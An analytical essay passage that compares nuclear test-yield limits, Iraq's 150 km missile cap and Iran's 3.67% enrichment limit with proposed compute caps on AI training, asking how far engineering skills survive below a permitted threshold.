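The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons (150,000 tons of TNT), about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). The most powerful American test, in 1954, had reached 15,000 kilotons, a hundred times the limit. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* notes that both countries conducted many tests above 150 kilotons in the 1960s, so the treaty ended work that their engineers had done regularly.

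American officials considered skills when they prepared for the negotiations, unlike those who have proposed compute caps. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) asked for terms that would let the United States modernise its weapons, certify those in service and keep the resources behind its technical capability. It suggested defining the limit as a seismic magnitude of 5.8, which each side could measure from a distance. The final choice of limit was political. Timerbaev recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegations left a blank in the draft for Nixon and Brezhnev to fill in the number.

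Both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, although the treaty entered into force only in 1990. Testing continued at a steady pace. A history of the US programme hosted by FAS gives an average of 20 tests a year through the 1970s and 1980s.

Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, reviewed nuclear test results for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They had high confidence in the weapons that the United States planned to keep, based on more than 1,000 tests. About 150 of these were tests of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years, most of them under the 150-kiloton limit. This is good evidence that permitted tests kept designers able to build and certify such weapons, but much weaker evidence about whether they could still build weapons of many megatons, because nobody asked them to prove it.

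The limit preserved so much because designers could practise the hardest steps without setting off the largest bombs. In a modern weapon, a fission bomb called the primary sets off a larger second stage. Drell and colleagues thought that a serious fault might require testing the primary at full yield and igniting the second stage, and that useful tests of this kind would exceed about 10 kilotons. A limit of 150 kilotons leaves plenty of room for such tests.

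### The dispute over tests below a kiloton

By 1995 governments were negotiating a comprehensive ban, and American officials disagreed about whether it should permit very small tests. The issue was how much a laboratory could learn at each yield. The table compares the conclusions of Drell and colleagues with a later assessment in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Drell and colleagues were concerned with maintaining existing American weapons, while the later assessment covers what a country with long testing experience could achieve.

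| Yield | Use for existing US weapons (Drell and colleagues) | Use for an experienced country (National Research Council) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds of TNT | At best, confirms safety in an accident, which the United States did not need to reconfirm | Under 1 ton: settles some questions about stockpiled weapons and design software |
| Up to 100 tons | Shows part of the early fission process, but may mislead | Helps develop low-yield weapons |
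| About 500 tons | Shows whether boosting starts | 100 tons to 1 kiloton: checks some untested designs and compact weapons |
| Above about 10 kilotons | Could certify a repair to a seriously faulty weapon | Allows full development of new thermonuclear weapons |

Boosting explains the large difference between 100-ton and 500-ton tests. In boosting, a small amount of gas inside the primary undergoes fusion and greatly increases the yield. Supporters of 500-ton tests told Drell and colleagues that once a test has ignited the gas, designers can extrapolate to the full yield of an identical primary with some confidence. A 100-ton test stops before the gas ignites. Small AI runs can likewise miss faults that appear only above a certain size, such as Meta's network start-up failure. In both fields, how much a fivefold change in the limit matters depends on whether it crosses such a threshold.

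Drell and colleagues added that the 500-ton tests would have to continue indefinitely, because a few years of them would improve theory and software but could not show whether weapons rebuilt decades later would still work. Permitting the tests forever would turn the comprehensive ban into another threshold treaty. The panel preferred to spend the effort on inspecting weapons, widening their safety margins and running experiments without a nuclear explosion.

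The panel's conclusions were contentious. Richard Garwin, a panel member, recounts in a paper hosted by FAS that a senator read an excerpt out of context to support $50 million for tests at the smallest yields. Another passage in the Congressional Record calls the study "a political report, not a technical report". The panel assumed that the United States would design no new weapons, which made the skill of inventing them less important.

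The weapons laboratories later moved closer to the panel's view. Their leaders told the National Research Council that they would rather spend money on simulation and other experiments than on tests of a few pounds. Some specialists still favoured such tests because they would keep people in practice at the different parts of a nuclear test.

After the United States stopped testing in 1958, its laboratories found that some weapons already in production might not be safe in an accident. They solved the problem with 46 experiments, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. But the people who did this had recently worked on full-size tests. The National Research Council judged that countries with less experience would gain less from small tests, and that even Russia and China would probably need several multi-kiloton tests before deploying strategic weapons unlike those they had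 already tested. Small-scale practice therefore maintains old knowledge much better than it creates new knowledge. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 supports the same conclusion.

Countries can also prepare before a limit takes effect. France used its last tests, in 1995, to validate a "robust warhead" concept because it knew it could not test the eventual replacement warheads or guarantee exact copies of the old ones. An AI company could similarly use its last unrestricted training run to validate a design that tolerates small errors, so that a less practised team could repeat it.

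A presidential directive required the United States to be able to resume nuclear testing within 24 to 36 months, so the government did not rely on its scientists to stay ready by themselves. The National Research Council found that this needed a test site, special equipment and specialised knowledge, some of which the government had to maintain separately from its work on existing weapons. *Nevada Test Site* (Keilers, 1995) reviewed two exercises that staff at the site held in 1995. The 24 to 36 months is a poor estimate of relearning time, because regulations might cause more delay than technical work, but it does show that even a rich government with a funded programme planned for a restart to take years.

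### Iraq's 150-kilometre missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 banned Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but let it keep ballistic missiles with a range of up to 150 km. Before the war, Iraq had modified Soviet Scud missiles to fly 650 km, so the limit was less than a quarter of its longest proven range.

The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) gives the fullest account of what followed. The group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, interviewed officials and examined captured documents. It concluded that permitted projects had kept Iraq's scientists and technicians employed and its factories largely intact, which gave the country "a potential breakout capability". It found no sign that Iraq had started the projects of the 1990s for that purpose, which suggests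 that skills can survive under a limit even if nobody is trying to preserve them.

The best evidence comes from Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile. Iraq started work on its permitted liquid-fuelled missiles in the early 1990s, drawing on its experience with Scuds and on engines from the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The early design was 500 mm wide and unstable in flight. In 1993 an Iraqi engineer proposed widening it to 750 mm. UN inspectors replied in 1994 that a missile with a range under 150 km didn't need to be that wide, and limited the diameter to 600 mm.

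Iraq struggled with the narrow version of the missile for years. Inspectors left in 1998, and in June 2001 the minister in charge approved a wider one, 760 mm across. It flew that August and reached the army in December. The Iraq Survey Group reports that Iraq admitted to at least 13 flights beyond the 150 km limit. In February 2003 an international panel of experts judged that the missile broke the rules, and inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 of them. UNMOVIC (2004), the UN inspection body, wrote that the Survey Group's account of Iraq's missile purchases matched its own findings.

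The six-month breakout, from approval to deployment, reflected earlier work and foreign help as well as the team's skill. The engineers were reviving an eight-year-old idea, and they built early versions from the airframes of an existing cruise missile. Russian specialists reviewed the design, and Iraq imported at least 380 engines. Permitted work had kept together a team that could use this help.

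Iraq made much less progress on longer-range missiles. The Iraq Survey Group found plans for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km. Some combined several SA-2 engines, and one project needed a rocket motor up to a metre across. Technicians tried to make a prototype motor from part of an abandoned giant gun, but could not weld the materials together. None of the missiles reached production. UN inspectors had destroyed much of the equipment for large solid-fuel motors, and according to the Iraq Survey Group, this confined the large-motor project to research and development.

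The investigators still believed that Iraq could have advanced quickly if ordered to proceed. That judgement concerns something that never happened and rests partly on interviews with former officials whose accounts conflicted. There is strong evidence that permitted work preserved enough skill to exceed the limit slightly, but only weak evidence that it preserved enough to build a missile with several times the permitted range.

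Some skills also survived without permitted practice. Iraq had made crude chemical and biological warheads before the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq designed new ones for the Al Samoud missile, but judged that a small team of specialists could have reproduced the old type within weeks. The skill apparently survived more than ten years of a complete ban because the task was simple and some of the same people remained. Complicated work can be easier to disrupt. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law ran the weapons programmes and chose their key staff, and when he fled in 1995, work on long-range missiles stopped until 1998.

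A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so inspectors had to police more than range. Engineers had reduced the original Al Samoud's payload from 300 kg to between 200 and 250 kg to reach 150 km. The rule on diameter was harder to evade and may have held Iraq back more than the range limit did. Rules on the number of connected chips or the speed of their links could supplement a FLOP cap in the same way.

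### Iran's 3.67% uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to a few percent, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67% for 15 years. Measured by uranium-235 concentration, that limit is only about 3% of the way from natural to weapons-grade uranium.

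In terms of work, it would be about two thirds of the way. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The effort is

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their fractions of uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium takes about 193 SWU. The table divides that work into steps.

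| Level reached | Uranium left, for 1 kg at 90% | Work done so far | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 3.67% | 27 kg | 124 SWU | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

The early steps take the most work because they process the most material. By the time the uranium reaches 3.67%, the centrifuges have already removed 191 of the 217 kg they have to remove. The exact share of the work depends on how the operator handles the waste. If the later steps leave waste with the same enrichment as natural uranium, which the operator can feed back in, reaching 3.67% takes 73% of the work.

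A limit on the enrichment level alone would therefore have given little protection. With enough 3.67% uranium in stock, the same centrifuges could produce enough material for a weapon in about a third of the time needed with natural uranium. The negotiators aimed for a breakout time of at least one year. To achieve this, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg and its installed centrifuges by about two thirds.

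The stock limit was a large part of what kept Iran from having enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* estimates that 190,000 SWU a year could supply almost 50 weapons, which implies about 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium for each. The limit allowed 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching all of it further would yield less than 8 kg at 90%, well short of one weapon.

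#### What Iranian engineers could practise

EEAS's *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear annex, let Iran operate 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, for ten years. Its operators could keep feeding gas, balancing machines and replacing those that failed. These are most of the skills they would need to enrich uranium to 90%, since the same machines can enrich to that level. Carrigan's example of rotors that failed because people had touched them with bare hands shows how much of this work is learned by doing.

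The annex was much stricter about more advanced centrifuges. For ten years Iran could test only a few newer models with uranium, including a single IR-5 and a group of up to ten IR-4s. It had to wait eight and a half years before testing up to 30 of the IR-6 and IR-8. Iran also had to remix the enriched and depleted uranium from its IR-6 and IR-8 groups so that the tests wouldn't add to its stock. It could still simulate new designs on computers, including at universities, but it needed approval from a commission of the parties to build a prototype.

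These rules separated two kinds of skill that a single numerical limit would not have distinguished. They kept routine operation in practice on thousands of machines but limited the development of better centrifuges to small groups. Negotiators of a compute cap could similarly allow large clusters to repeat old training recipes while restricting new methods to small experiments.

Later events suggest that the operating skill survived. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began enriching uranium beyond 3.67% in July 2019 and to 60% by April 2021. But Iran had already enriched to nearly 20% before the deal, and it stayed fully within the limits for only about three and a half years. The case is therefore strong evidence that people who keep running the same equipment can cross a limit quickly, but poor evidence about what happens over the ten or fifteen years the negotiators planned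 for.

### How well do these cases fit compute?

Under a FLOP cap, as under these limits, work just below the number is nearly the same as work just above it, and legal and illegal work can share equipment, staff and suppliers. A FLOP cap would also be partly a political choice, as the treaty limits were. According to an article in War on the Rocks, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, though neither figure came from technical analysis.

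The comparison with uranium enrichment is misleading for FLOP, however. Low-enriched uranium has already had most of the enrichment work required for a bomb, whereas a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has had at most a thousandth of the computation in a 10^27 run. A violator cannot stockpile legal runs and combine them into a frontier run. The comparison fits skills better. The first stages of learning to train models may take most of the total effort, as the early stages of enrichment do, and engineers could complete them under a low cap. This seems likely for recipe design, because recipes carry over well from small runs. Operating a large cluster looks more like boosting, because some lessons can't be learned below a certain size.

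What a compute cap permits also changes much faster than what a limit on explosive yield permits. A 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, so the work weapons designers could legally do stayed just as close to the forbidden work. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models under the same FLOP cap, which changes how the legal work compares with the forbidden work. War on the Rocks lists this among the problems for verification. A compute treaty that lasted as long as Iran's enrichment limit would need many revisions, and each could change which skills stayed in use.

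AI also has a far larger civilian industry. Governments paid nuclear designers to stay in practice, and Drell and colleagues worried that the laboratories would struggle to motivate staff without the excitement of new designs and tests. AI companies would pay for practice only if it helped their business. Commercial demand would keep many people training small models and running large inference clusters, probably many more than any weapons programme employed, but it would not reliably fund practice for a forbidden training run.

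Civilian use makes monitoring harder too. War on the Rocks contrasts missile silos, which satellites can identify, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. It places AI clusters between the two, because they are large and visible but run permitted and forbidden work on the same chips. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn commercial or military secrets.

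Software is easier to copy than weapons hardware. Iraq's engineers knew what a large rocket motor required but lacked the means to make one, and the destruction of their equipment delayed them for years. An AI team can copy training code, tested settings and model weights in hours, so destroying one copy achieves little if another exists. Copies preserve training recipes better than they preserve the skill of operating a cluster or judging what to do when a training run goes badly. Chips are the closest equivalent to the equipment Iraq lacked, and most compute-cap proposals would leave them in place.

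Secret practice may also be easier in AI than in nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and the National Research Council estimates that an ordinary underground test of 90 tons in hard rock would have a 90% chance of detection across Asia, Europe and North Africa. A training run produces no signal that instruments can pick up from another continent. But staying in practice takes repetition, which raises the chance of being caught. The National Research Council calculates that a country with a 90% chance of hiding one test has only a 73% chance of hiding three. If each secret training run independently carried the same 10% risk of detection, a team that practised once a month would have a 28% chance of going unnoticed for a year.
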